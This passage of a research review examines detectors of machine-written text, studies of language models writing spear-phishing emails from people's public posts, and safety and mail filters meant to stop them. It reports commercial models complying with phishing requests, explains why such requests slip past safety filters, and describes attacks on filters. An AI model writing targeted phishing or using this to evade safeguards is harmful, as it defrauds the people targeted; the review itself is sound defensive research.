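Each rewrite then joins the pool, so three rounds of rewriting 256 training texts leave 256 originals and 768 rewrites. A rewrite that looks human enough can become the sample that later rewrites imitate, so the attacker can improve as the detector does, although nobody trains the generator. Duan and colleagues support this with training curves in which the attacker's and the detector's errors rise and fall together. This is weak evidence, since a run of difficult passages would have the same effect. Running the system with a pool that never grows would be a better test.

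Three students who spoke English as a second language rated texts from 1 to 5 for how human they seemed. The human originals averaged 3.73, REACT's rewrites of them 3.56 and plain rewrites by a language model 2.79. The difference between the originals and REACT's rewrites was not statistically significant, though with 100 texts a small real difference could easily go unnoticed.

The generator may also change more than style. In one example, it turned a one-sentence description of a video game into a paragraph by someone who keeps coming back to the game, inventing that person's experience, and the average rating rose from 2 to 4. Duan and colleagues instruct the generator to keep the meaning, but they don't report how often it succeeds.

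### The detector's two goals

The detector, also built on RoBERTa, first trains for three passes on the original texts alone. It then trains for three more passes with the rewrites added, and this second stage has two objectives.

REACT is trained on original texts, which keep their true labels, and on the attacker's rewrites, which are all labelled machine-written. Training gives errors on rewrites half the weight of errors on originals, because the attacker produces so many rewrites that the detector could otherwise learn to label everything machine-written.

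The other goal concerns the vector, or list of numbers, into which the detector converts each text. Training measures the similarity between a text's vector and its rewrite's, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity should be at least 0.9 if a machine wrote the original and at most 0.3 if a person did. A human text and its rewrite are usually about the same thing, so the detector can separate them only by how they are written. RADAR's training had no such pairs.

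### Where the lead comes from

Duan and colleagues trained REACT 48 times, once for each combination of four public collections of human and machine text, four training sizes and three random samples of training texts. Each test used 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts. Three of the eight rival detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model and need almost no training. The other five are trained classifiers, including RADAR, from 2023, and GREATER, an adversarially trained detector whose lead author also worked on REACT.

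The main score is F1, which here combines the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. On a test where half the texts are machine-written, a detector that labels everything machine-written scores 67%, and one that labels everything human scores 0. PECOLA, a competing detector, had an F1 of 1% after training on 32 texts from one collection, although it labelled half the test texts correctly.

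REACT's average F1 was 93.72%, which is 4.95 points above GREATER, the best rival. Attacks succeeded against REACT 10.04% of the time on average, 3.66 points less often than against the best rival in each setting. Breaking the averages down by training size changes the picture:

| Training texts | F1, REACT | F1, GREATER | Attack success, REACT | Attack success, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
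| 32 | 91.2% | 77.6% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| 64 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 128 | 94.3% | 92.4% | 8.9% | 13.4% |
| 256 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 9.7% | 11.9% |

More than two thirds of REACT's lead in F1 comes from the runs with 32 texts, and the lead almost disappears with 256. On RAID, the hardest collection, Fast-DetectGPT labelled 86.4% of texts correctly after calibration on 32 examples, while REACT labelled 79.3% correctly. Fast-DetectGPT needs almost no training, so it is an obvious choice for a defender with very few examples.

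One attack replaces some of the words, another paraphrases the text, a third translates it into German and back, and the fourth has a language model rewrite it using pairs of machine and human texts as examples. The attack success rate is the share of machine texts that the detector recognised before the attack and missed afterwards. The fourth attack used DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model than the one REACT trained against, so the low success rates are encouraging evidence that REACT's robustness transfers to attackers it didn't train against. But REACT missed 22.9% of the attacked texts on RAID, and none of the four attacks, as Duan and colleagues describe them, uses REACT's verdict to revise a text.

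REACT also did well on a collection it was not trained on. After training on OUTFOX, a set of essays, it correctly labelled 86.6% of texts in a question-and-answer set, while the other trained detectors averaged between 35% and 53%. The comparison with RADAR, a 2023 detector, is unreliable because RADAR scored exactly 35.40% at every training size with no variation between samples, which suggests that the same fixed copy was tested each time.

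### Poor rewrites can make a detector worse

Replacing the retrieved samples with a fixed instruction raised the average attack success rate from 10.04% to 23.53%. Most of the increase came from RAID. With 256 training texts from RAID, attacks fooled the ordinary classifier 28.5% of the time, REACT without retrieval 61.7% and the full system 20.1%. Training on the weaker attacks generated without retrieval was therefore worse in this case than not training on attacks at all, perhaps because the detector learned the quirks of one kind of rewrite. Removing the similarity goal instead raised the average to 20.84%.

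Choosing the samples by their scores also seems to matter. The generator did worse when given up to five pairs of human and machine texts as examples than when given REACT's two extreme-scoring samples.

### Making more training data

The assumption that training texts are scarce is somewhat at odds with a method that has a language model write hundreds of them. Anyone who can run a generator can easily produce machine-written text, but text that certainly came from people is scarce.

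In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) took human text from scientific papers submitted before ChatGPT's release. They removed one passage at a time and had one of 15 language models write a replacement, given the rest of the paper. This produced 47,000 pairs of mathematical proofs and 45,000 pairs of prose passages. As in REACT, the human and machine passages in each pair share a subject and setting, but the machine passage is new writing rather than a rewording of the human one.

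Their detector caught 93% of the prose written by the leading models at a cut-off that wrongly flags 0.1% of human passages. REACT caught 81% of machine texts on average, and 63% on RAID, at a cut-off that wrongly flags 1%. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a defender who can collect thousands of old human texts in the right genre probably has little need for a method designed to work with 32.

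### Ten rounds in 2024

REACT pits its attacker against its detector for three passes over a small training set. Zhou, He and Sun (2024), in *Humanizing Machine-Generated Content*, ran a longer contest with far more data. Their attacker used no retrieval and swapped individual words for plausible alternatives. In each of ten rounds, it attacked new texts, and the detector then trained on most of the results.

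The attack succeeded almost every time in round one and 95% of the time in round three. Its success rate fell to 41% in round five, 13% in round seven and 9% in round eight, then rose to 15% by round ten, so the detector had stopped improving. The time needed to attack one text rose from 9 to 33 seconds. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker and detector reached a balance after about seven rounds and 50,000 adversarial examples, with roughly one attack in ten still succeeding.

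The detector also wrongly flagged more human texts as the rounds went on. The scores that Zhou and colleagues report for each round imply that this error rate rose from about 2% at the start to about 10% in rounds seven and eight. Attack success rates don't reflect this increase, because they count only machine texts.

REACT has a similar problem. Its accuracy and F1 together imply that it misclassified about 8% of human texts as machine-written on average, and about a quarter on RAID with 32 training texts.

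### People who polish their own prose

All of those human texts were unaltered. Many people now write a paragraph themselves and ask a language model to tidy it, and REACT's training may make it more likely to flag their text as machine-written. The attacker rewrites the human training texts as well as the machine ones. Duan and colleagues label the rewritten human texts machine-written too, and use them as extra training data rather than as attacks. The similarity goal then pushes each human text away from its rewrite.

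Duan and colleagues never test what this does to polished human prose, because every attack in their experiments starts from a machine text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) criticises robustness tests in general for attacking only the machine-written texts and leaving the human ones unchanged.

The label is defensible for some purposes. REACT's rewrites change the style of a whole passage, not just its grammar, so a reader who wants to know whether a model chose the words would want them flagged. But a teacher or an editor usually wants to know whether the person did the work, and many rules allow polishing.

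Other detectors have trouble with polished text even without such training. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), the detector GLTR flagged 6.8% of untouched human texts and 40.9% of human texts with extremely minor edits by GPT-4o.

Newer commercial detectors do better, but not well enough to justify accusations. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish peer reviews that people had written in 2017 or earlier. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as AI-written, compared with 0% and 1% of the originals. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so if every reviewer had polished their text, a 3% rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations.

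*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports much higher rates for lightly edited abstracts of scientific papers, between 64% and 80% for Pangram and between 38% and 49% for GPTZero. Part of the difference may be because Saha and colleagues counted only the label "AI" as a flag, not "mixed".

REACT has no label between human and machine, and it gives one verdict for a whole document. Duan and colleagues list this among its limitations and recommend that people review its results. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector with four labels: human text, machine text, human text polished by a model, and machine text disguised as human. REACT was trained with the last two under the same label.

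*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates, for each word, whether a model edited it and how heavily, instead of giving a single verdict on the text. The score for a whole text is the share of edited words multiplied by the average strength of the edits. A model that changes 40% of the words at a strength of 0.25 gives the same score, 0.1, as one that changes 10% of them completely, but an editor can tell the two cases apart from the estimates for each word. The score rose when a model edited a human text further and hardly changed when a person did the editing. *MixDetect* distinguished edited words from unedited ones with a ROC-AUC of 88.5%, so it still mislabels many words.

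## Spear-phishing emails written from public posts

In spear phishing, a criminal tailors a fraudulent message to one person or organisation. Tailoring was effective even before language models existed. Jagatic and colleagues reported in 2007 that fraudulent emails succeeded 72% of the time when they drew on the target's social network and 16% when they did not. But researching each target took time.

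In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used language models to read a person's public Instagram posts and write a spear-phishing email aimed at that person. The researchers never sent any of the emails.

The researchers drew 200 accounts at random from 10,000 public ones and collected up to 20 posts from each, for a total of 3,268. GPT-4o described the pictures. Five models then wrote 17,916 emails covering seven kinds of deception and five kinds of personal context. Three of the models were commercial (GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and two were open (Gemma 7B and Llama 3.3), and all date from 2024 or earlier. The three commercial models complied, although companies train such models to refuse phishing requests. Any model could decline if the posts gave it too little to work with, and Gemini declined far more often than Gemma, writing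 1,423 emails to Gemma's 5,045. Each email cost less than a cent. The experiment had no feedback loop.

### Ten posts and one or two details

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person. They rely mainly on normalised entropy, which they compute after each additional post:

$$\frac{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the word $x$'s share of all the words the person has posted so far, and $n$ is the number of different words. The value is 1 if the person uses every word equally often, and lower if a few words dominate. By the tenth post, adding another post changed the value by less than 0.01. The variety of name types in the posts, such as people, organisations and dates, also levelled off between the eighth and twelfth posts.

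But this formula measures vocabulary, so a first post of three different words scores the maximum of 1 even though it reveals almost nothing about its writer. New names kept appearing at about 0.6 per post without levelling off, so by that measure the later posts were still informative. Comparing emails written from five, ten and twenty posts would be a better test, but the researchers did not do this.

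A person's posts contained eight or nine different names on average, but the models used only one or two details from the posts in an email. The emails contained between 17 and 50 names, most of which the models made up. (That seems too many for texts of about 200 tokens, so the counts may cover several emails to the same person.) Unlike a stranger, the person an email is meant for can often tell which details are real.

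### A weak baseline

For comparison, the researchers took 6,000 phishing emails that people had reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, since September 2023. Three language models classified 3,937 of them as spear phishing, then answered yes-or-no questions about their quality, as they had for the generated ones. In a sample of 150 generated emails, the models' answers matched those of two human annotators 97.75% of the time.

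The models rated 32.7% of the real emails persuasive, compared with 78% to 99.7% of the generated ones, depending on which model wrote them. They found multiple personal details in 8.6% of the real emails and in 75% to 92% of the generated ones.

The 8.6% figure undermines the comparison. An email had to be "targeted, personalized, and manipulative" to count as spear phishing, but more than nine in ten of those that passed contained almost nothing about their recipient, so the baseline is mostly ordinary phishing. It also leaves out the best real attacks, because the database holds only emails that someone recognised as fraudulent and reported.

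### Seventy readers and no clicks

The same weakness affects the test with people. The researchers recruited 70 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants, and split them into two equal groups. One group read generated phishing emails and the other read real ones from the database. Each participant rated how suspicious three phishing emails and two ordinary ones seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails averaged 4.44.

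The ordinary emails came from the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Their suspicion ratings averaged 3.11 in the group that saw generated phishing and 2.83 in the other, so readers found the generated phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine office mail. But a stranger's old work email is likely to seem a little odd out of context. Participants also answered eight questions about topics such as persuasion and emotional manipulation before they rated suspicion, which may have made them more suspicious of every email.

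The study did not measure clicks. Participants saw screenshots of emails that were not about them, with the links and personal identifiers removed. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues say that the ratings show how plausible the emails look to a neutral reader, and that testing them on the people they were written for would raise ethical problems. It is hard to guess whether those people would find the emails more or less convincing. A reference to a recent trip means more to the person who took it than to a stranger, but that person would also notice an invented friend or event.

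Participants rated 35 of the 17,916 emails. The researchers picked these as representative examples instead of drawing them at random, which may also have favoured the generated emails.

### Counting clicks at a university

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) counted clicks in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They ran the experiment as part of the regular phishing training at a university in Braunschweig, Germany, that has 7,741 employees.

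A program searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 employees. Small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters and run on the researchers' own hardware, summarised the results into a profile and wrote an email based on it. The models' output did not reliably follow the required format at first, so the researchers fine-tuned the one that wrote the emails on invented profiles and matching emails generated by GPT-4o. Unlike the Diamond set of ranking attacks, this training data was not filtered for success.

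The team sent personalised emails to 3,310 people. Most other employees got one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person. For a further 100 people, a senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email.

The reported click rates were 10.0% for the models' personalised emails, 3.7% and 4.1% for the generic ones, and 24.2% for the researcher's. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls the personalised emails "three times as effective as generic ones".

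This comparison mixes two kinds of people. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, whereas most of those who got a generic one had none. Czybik and colleagues anticipated the problem and also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information. Their click rates, averaged over three subgroups of similar size, allow a fairer comparison:

| Email | No public information | Some public information |
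|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Personalised, written by small models | none sent | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a researcher | none sent | 24.2% |

(The 10.4% counts only delivered emails, as the study does for the other groups. The reported 10.0% divides by all emails sent.)

Among people with public information, personalised emails were clicked about one and a half times as often as GPT-4o's generic email and about twice as often as the human-written one. These ratios are rough because the generic figures for this group are based on only 15 to 20 clicks each. Each generic email was also a single text, one a survey invitation and the other a password reset, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than the personal details.

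More information about a person did not make the emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues split the recipients into three equal groups by profile length. The click rates were 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for the longest. They found that the models paraphrased long profiles more and kept fewer specifics, which they think made the emails vaguer. But people with long public profiles may also be used to unsolicited invitations, and they clicked slightly less on generic emails too.

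The human researcher's 24.2% click rate comes from 24 clicks on 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%. Even the low end is well above the models' rate. But the models were faster. At seven minutes per email, the researcher would get about two clicks per hour of work. The models needed about 45 seconds per email on one graphics processor, at a cost of roughly three cents, and would get about eight clicks per hour.

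All these rates probably understate the danger elsewhere. The university had trained its employees in previous years and warned them a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. But it also set its spam filter to let the emails through, and a real attacker would not have that help. The researchers used small models for secrecy, as a criminal might, but ChatGPT wrote better profiles in an informal trial.

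### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

News reports often say that 54% of people click on phishing emails written by AI and only 12% click on those written by people. A typical example is *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones*, from the Philippine outlet Inquirer. The figures first circulated in late 2024, and Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published them in a journal in June 2026, in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*.

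The study had 101 participants in four groups. The 12% is for the control group, which received existing scam emails from online databases. Emails that human experts wrote for each recipient got 54%, the same as the fully automated ones, and automated emails that a person then improved got 56%. The study therefore shows that tailored emails do much better than stock scams, but not that a language model writes better phishing emails than a skilled person.

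It doesn't show that they are equally good, either. With about 25 people per group, 54% is 13 or 14 clicks, so the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. The much larger German experiment found that a person did better, as did an earlier one by Heiding and others with 112 participants. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of that earlier experiment, GPT-4's emails had click rates of up to 44%, and emails that people wrote with psychological techniques had rates of up to 79%. Heiding's automated tool drew accurate profiles in 88% of cases, which may help explain why it did better than the small models in Braunschweig, though the two groups of recipients were also very different.

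The setting may matter more than who writes the email. Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment by Weinz and others that sent generic model-written emails to 36,699 people in various organisations. In some organisations, mainly smaller companies, more than 30% of recipients clicked, about three times the rate for personalised emails in Braunschweig.

Another widely reported pair of numbers, 28% against 21%, comes from a sorting test rather than from clicks. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), from Brigham Young University in Utah, studied text messages. Volunteers gave the researchers some personal information. GPT-4 and 99 students, most of whom were studying cybersecurity or deception, used it to write messages. In the test, 25 of the volunteers each sorted 12 printed messages from most to least convincing and marked the point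 above which they would have clicked.

The volunteers rated 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages (28%) above the threshold, and 32 of the students' 150 (21.3%). The difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.18$). When asked which messages a machine had written, the volunteers were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would give.

In September 2026, the Utah news outlet KSL reported that the study's AI messages "fooled people about 28% of the time" and that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases". The 28% is based on what people said they would do with a sheet of paper in front of them, so nobody was actually fooled. The 80% is the estimated probability that GPT-4's messages were better than the students' by any margin, which Francia and colleagues put at 80.3%. They estimated only a 19.9% chance that GPT-4's messages raised the odds of a click by more than half. The students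 also wrote their messages in early 2023, taking about 15 minutes for up to four, so the study provides little evidence about skilled fraudsters or today's models.

### Why the requests look harmless

Since people are poor at spotting such emails, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues studied ways to stop them before a model writes them. They tested three open safety filters: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. GPT-4 wrote 50 variants of each of 35 phishing requests, 1,750 in total. Given these requests, GPT-4 itself wrote a phishing email for 82% of them, and its safeguards blocked the rest.

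| Filter | Default | With a written policy | With a policy and step-by-step checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 12.1% | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| WildGuard | 19.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |

By default, little in these requests triggered the safety filters. These filters classify a request by its content, and people often ask for each part for honest reasons. Marketers ask for summaries of what customers post, and a person might ask for a warm note to an old friend that mentions a recent holiday. The harm comes from how the sender intends to use the email, which the request need not mention. Personal context makes detection harder. A mass-produced scam needs a pretext that could apply to anybody, such as a blocked account, and filters have already processed many of those, whereas a message about somebody's hobby looks like friendly correspondence.

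Llama Guard's 0% may partly reflect the test format. The researchers measured each filter's probability of answering "yes" or "no", but Meta trained Llama Guard to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The format alone can't explain the failure, because Llama Guard scored 92.7% in the same format once it had the policy.

The written policy described four stages of an attack, from gathering details on social media to producing an email ready to send, and included three worked examples. Filters had to reject any request that matched at least one stage. For the results in the last column, they also had to look for evidence of each stage before giving a verdict, which helped WildGuard but made the other two filters worse.

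The improvement is large, but the conditions were close to ideal for the defence. The same researchers designed the requests and wrote the policy, and the requests contain the stages that the policy describes. An attacker who worked differently might use none of those stages.

The rule is also so broad that it could catch many honest requests, such as one for a wedding speech based on the couple's posts. The researchers did not measure how often the three filters raise false alarms, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored 100%, as in SALF's all-fake test.

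The researchers measured false alarms for two detectors they trained themselves. The first, built on RoBERTa, caught 96% of the phishing requests in its test set and flagged none of 200 harmless ones. But the harmless requests asked for ordinary emails like those in the Enron archive, so the detector could do well by flagging any request that mentions someone's posts.

The second checks a request after each new sentence, so that it can stop an attack early. It caught 97% of the partial requests that already contained something malicious and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. Some of those others were the innocent first sentences of phishing requests, so the rate for honest users may be lower than 8%. Filters that check the finished email are a separate defence, which the study does not cover.

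### A safety filter that looks up past cases

A written policy tells a filter what to look for, and somebody has to write a new one for each new kind of misuse. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a filter built at Apple that uses examples instead. It keeps a collection of past requests, each labelled as harmful or harmless. When a new request arrives, it retrieves the most similar ones and reads them with their labels before it decides. If a user of a music app asks for songs like one with a violent title, a labelled example can show the filter that the phrase is a song name.

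The collection grows after the filter goes into use. Users and moderators report cases, and a case enters the collection only if enough people and models label it and they all agree. A language model also writes examples of misuse that the company's policy forbids but users have not yet tried.

Similar wording doesn't always mean similar intent, so retrieval can mislead the filter. Guo and colleagues therefore train it on bad examples as well as good ones. For a request $x$ with the correct label $y$, the training reduces

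$$-\log p(y \mid x, D) \;-\; \lambda \log p(y \mid x, D')$$

where $D$ is the set of retrieved examples, $D'$ is a deliberately corrupted set and $\lambda$ sets how much the corrupted set counts. Suppose the filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with good examples and 0.4 with bad ones. With $\lambda$ at 1, the first term is 0.11 and the second 0.92, so the filter learns mostly to resist the bad examples. To make the corrupted sets, another language model writes variants that may contradict the label, and the researchers also switch to different search methods, let in less similar examples and add typing errors.

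This is adversarial training against the filter's own retrieval, because most of the corruption is in the evidence, whereas RADAR corrupts the text to be judged.

To separate the effects of retrieval and adversarial training, Guo and colleagues trained several versions of their model on one collection of requests and tested them on six. Retrieval alone raised the average F1 only from 0.557 to 0.563. Adding adversarial training, which uses corrupted examples, raised it to 0.600. On a hate-speech collection called Dynahate, where 71% of the retrieved examples were misleading, retrieval alone lowered the score from 0.528 to 0.471. Adversarial training raised it to 0.516, still slightly below the score without retrieval.

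A filter that checks every request must be fast, so the researchers trained a small model with 149 million parameters to reproduce the judgements of their adversarially trained model, which has 395 million. On the eight test collections that were new to it, the small model's average F1 was about 98.5% of that of WildGuard, which has 7 billion parameters. The small model answers in under 6 milliseconds, including the search, while WildGuard takes about 50.

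The ten collections in the main test cover matters such as hate speech, toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, but none is about phishing. WildGuard scored above 0.9 on six of them but caught only 19.2% of the phishing requests by default, so a high score on such collections is weak evidence that a model can detect spear phishing. ADRAG might do no better on phishing at first.

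The filter's design allows a quick fix, since a company could add labelled phishing requests to the collection without retraining the filter. The filter would then also retrieve some of those examples for the wedding speech request, and would have to disregard them as irrelevant.

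## Phishing filters trained and tested on generated emails

Checks on what people ask a commercial model to write can't stop a criminal who runs an open model on their own computer, but the recipient's mail filter can still block the emails. Filter developers can also use language models to generate as much phishing as they want for training. It is still unclear whether a filter trained on generated phishing catches the phishing that people actually receive. In the most direct test so far, the best such filter caught real phishing, but it flagged about eight times as much legitimate mail as the same filter trained on real emails.

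### Ten filters as released

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 56 studies of phishing written by language models. They then tested ten existing filters, without retraining them, on public collections of human-written and generated messages.

They scored each filter by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

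Here $TP$ is the number of phishing emails caught, $FN$ the number missed, $TN$ the number of legitimate emails let through and $FP$ the number wrongly flagged. A perfect filter scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a negative score means the filter does worse than guessing. A filter that catches 90 of 100 phishing emails and wrongly flags 10 of 100 legitimate ones scores 0.8.

MCC is useful because an unbalanced test set can't inflate it. If 95% of the test emails are phishing, a filter that flags every email has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 97%, but an MCC of 0.

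| Filter | Group | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | academic | 0.779 | 0.528 |
| ScamLLM | academic | 0.632 | 0.417 |
| PiMRef | academic | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| T5-Phishing | academic | 0.082 | −0.044 |
| SpamAssassin | industrial | 0.451 | 0.310 |
| Email Agent | industrial | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| Rspamd | industrial | 0.214 | 0.193 |
| SpamScanner | industrial | 0.141 | 0.097 |

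The other two, the academic XGBoost and the industrial PhishingV3, also did worse on generated messages, so only Email Agent improved. PhishingV3 was the best industrial filter. Neither the academic nor the industrial group was clearly better, since each had one or two useful filters and several that performed close to chance.

The industrial scores probably understate what a mail server achieves, because SpamAssassin and Rspamd normally also use technical information about the sender, and in the benchmark they received mostly text. "Industrial" is also a loose label for Email Agent and PhishingV3, which individual users published on GitHub. The benchmark includes neither Gmail's filter nor Microsoft's.

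Bethany and colleagues built T5-Phishing to recognise phishing emails written by language models, and in their own study it identified 98.96% of them. On generated emails from other sources, it did slightly worse than guessing. Something it learned in training evidently did not carry over to these emails, though the benchmark can't show what.

The filters' drop in performance from human-written to generated messages has a similar problem. The two sets come from different collections, so the filters may have struggled with unfamiliar sources rather than with machine writing itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two more controlled tests.

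### Changing only the rewriter or the generator

In one test, three programs rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages. One mainly swapped words for synonyms, one followed fixed rules, and one let a language model reword the messages fairly freely. SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym versions and 0.46 on the freely reworded ones. ScamLLM fell from 0.57 to 0.01, while SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. The original messages were the same, so the rewriting must have caused the differences.

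The other test kept the instructions fixed and changed the model that wrote the emails. These are the MCC scores of four of the filters:

| Generator | SecureNet | PhishingV3 | T5-Phishing | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.13 | 0.23 |
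| Ministral | 0.64 | 0.49 | −0.15 | 0.23 |

A developer who had tested PhishingV3 on five of these generators would have expected about 0.5 on the sixth and got 0.05.

Filters with the same MCC can make very different errors. SecureNet and XGBoost both score 0.20 on DeepSeek's emails, but SecureNet caught 7.4% of the phishing and XGBoost caught 87.8%. If half the messages were phishing, SecureNet would have flagged almost no legitimate mail and XGBoost about 70% of it. XGBoost classifies emails by features of their writing style, which is probably why it flags so many of them.

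The filters also depend heavily on how an email words its request. Among the freely rewritten messages, those that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed were 36 to 38 percentage points less likely to mention a login or an account than those they caught. The rewriting kept the aim of the fraud but removed some of the usual vocabulary.

### From generated mail to real mail

In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trained filters on generated emails and tested them on real ones. They wanted a filter small enough to run on a mail server or a phone.

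Their real emails come from five public collections. The phishing includes messages sent to a decoy mailbox and a Cambridge University archive, and most of the legitimate email is from Enron. Commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek then wrote new versions, both phishing and legitimate. A language model answered questions about each generated email, such as how urgent it sounded and how suspicious its link was, and the researchers used the answers to remove unconvincing examples. This procedure favours phishing that a model can easily recognise, unlike the Diamond set, which keeps the texts that fooled the target. The subtlest attacks may therefore never reach the filter.

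Each training run used 13,692 emails if they were all real or all generated, and 27,384 if the two were mixed. The researchers began with simple neural networks and added improvements, ending with distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a larger one. The larger model was MobileBERT, with 25.3 million parameters, and the small model had 4.5 million. The small model learned partly from the correct labels and partly from MobileBERT's probabilities, which were softened by halving its raw scores. For example, a 98% probability of phishing becomes 88%, which makes the larger model's uncertainty easier to see.

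The table shows how each filter performed on real mail after training on either real or generated mail. The shares of legitimate mail flagged are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall.

| Filter | Phishing caught, real training | Honest mail flagged, real training | Phishing caught, generated training | Honest mail flagged, generated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
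| Simple network (LSTM) | 84% | 11% | 45% | 5% |
| Two-directional network | 89% | 9% | 51% | 4% |
| With attention | 93% | 7% | 49% | 5% |
| With several attention heads | 95% | 6% | 63% | 6% |
| With distillation | 97% | 2% | 98% | 17% |

After training on generated emails, the first four filters missed between 37% and 55% of real phishing emails. The distilled filter missed 2%, but it also flagged about one in six legitimate emails. Out of 1,000 emails, 10 of them phishing, it would catch all ten and flag about 165 legitimate ones.

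Distillation probably helped because the teacher, MobileBERT, had already learned a lot about English from other text. Five larger pretrained models, trained on generated emails without a teacher, labelled 90% to 94% of real emails correctly, compared with about 99% after training on real emails. Part of the gain from distillation could also have come from real emails, because the published description doesn't rule out that MobileBERT saw some in its own phishing training and passed on some of what it learned from them.

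The test is also easier than it sounds, because the generated emails were modelled on the same public collections that supplied the real ones. A filter may have trained on a reworded version of an email it was tested on. Only the wording is new, so this year's phishing emails at another company would be a harder test.

Training on both kinds of mail brought the false alarms back down. The distilled filter then caught 95% of phishing and flagged about 2% of legitimate mail, but the test set had the same mixture of mail as the training set.

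### Ten-year-old phishing and 88 generated emails

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, tested the opposite direction. They trained their filters only on human-written emails, using phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 in the online archive Millersmiles and legitimate Enron emails from 1997 to 2001.

The best filter had an F1 of 99.5% on unseen emails from the same years and sources as its training data. Its F1 fell to 84.4% on later Enron mail and 4,491 later phishing emails, about a third of which came from an archive new to the filter. It still caught 93% of the phishing emails, but only 77% of the emails it flagged were phishing. All the legitimate mail came from one company, so the drop might be larger at another.

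For the test on generated mail, GPT-4o and Llama 3 wrote about 300 phishing emails impersonating well-known American brands. The researchers kept the 88 that looked realistic. Each filter caught between 46.6% and 100% of these, and the best filter from the earlier test caught all 88.

A perfect score on 88 emails is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. More importantly, the test included no honest generated emails, so it could not measure false alarms. The tests of SALF and of the three safety filters had the same gap.

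Kulal and colleagues also attacked their filters with small spelling changes, such as a zero in place of the letter "o". One attack program made a simple filter miss 431 of the 443 phishing emails it had previously recognised, using about 78 queries per email. The researchers' defence corrects the spelling and separates words that have been run together. After this cleaning, the filter recognised 406 of the 431 altered emails.

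But the attack program attacked the classifier without the correction step. An attacker who could query the complete system would look for changes that survive correction. Fluent generated emails also contain no errors to correct, and the step sometimes made results worse. Adding it lowered one filter's score on the 88 generated emails from 93% to 47%, and the best F1 on later mail, 86.6%, was achieved without it.

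### Learning the style instead of the fraud

Eskandarian and colleagues list 41,333 generated phishing emails and only 6,242 generated honest ones, whereas their real emails include 94,315 phishing and 528,685 honest. A filter trained on all of them could classify most of them correctly by treating anything that reads like a language model's writing as phishing and everything else as honest.

On the generated emails, this rule would have an accuracy of 87% and an F1 of 93%, but its MCC would be 0 and it would flag all 6,242 honest emails. Such a filter would stop a message from someone who had asked a model to correct their English, and let through a fraudulent one written by a person. REACT's training creates a similar risk for people who polish their own prose.

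The experiments were better balanced than these totals, since the reported scores imply that about 46% of the emails in each run were phishing. That share of 13,692 is almost exactly 6,242, the number listed for generated honest emails, so the two columns of the list may have been swapped. If so, the collection contains too much generated honest mail rather than too little.

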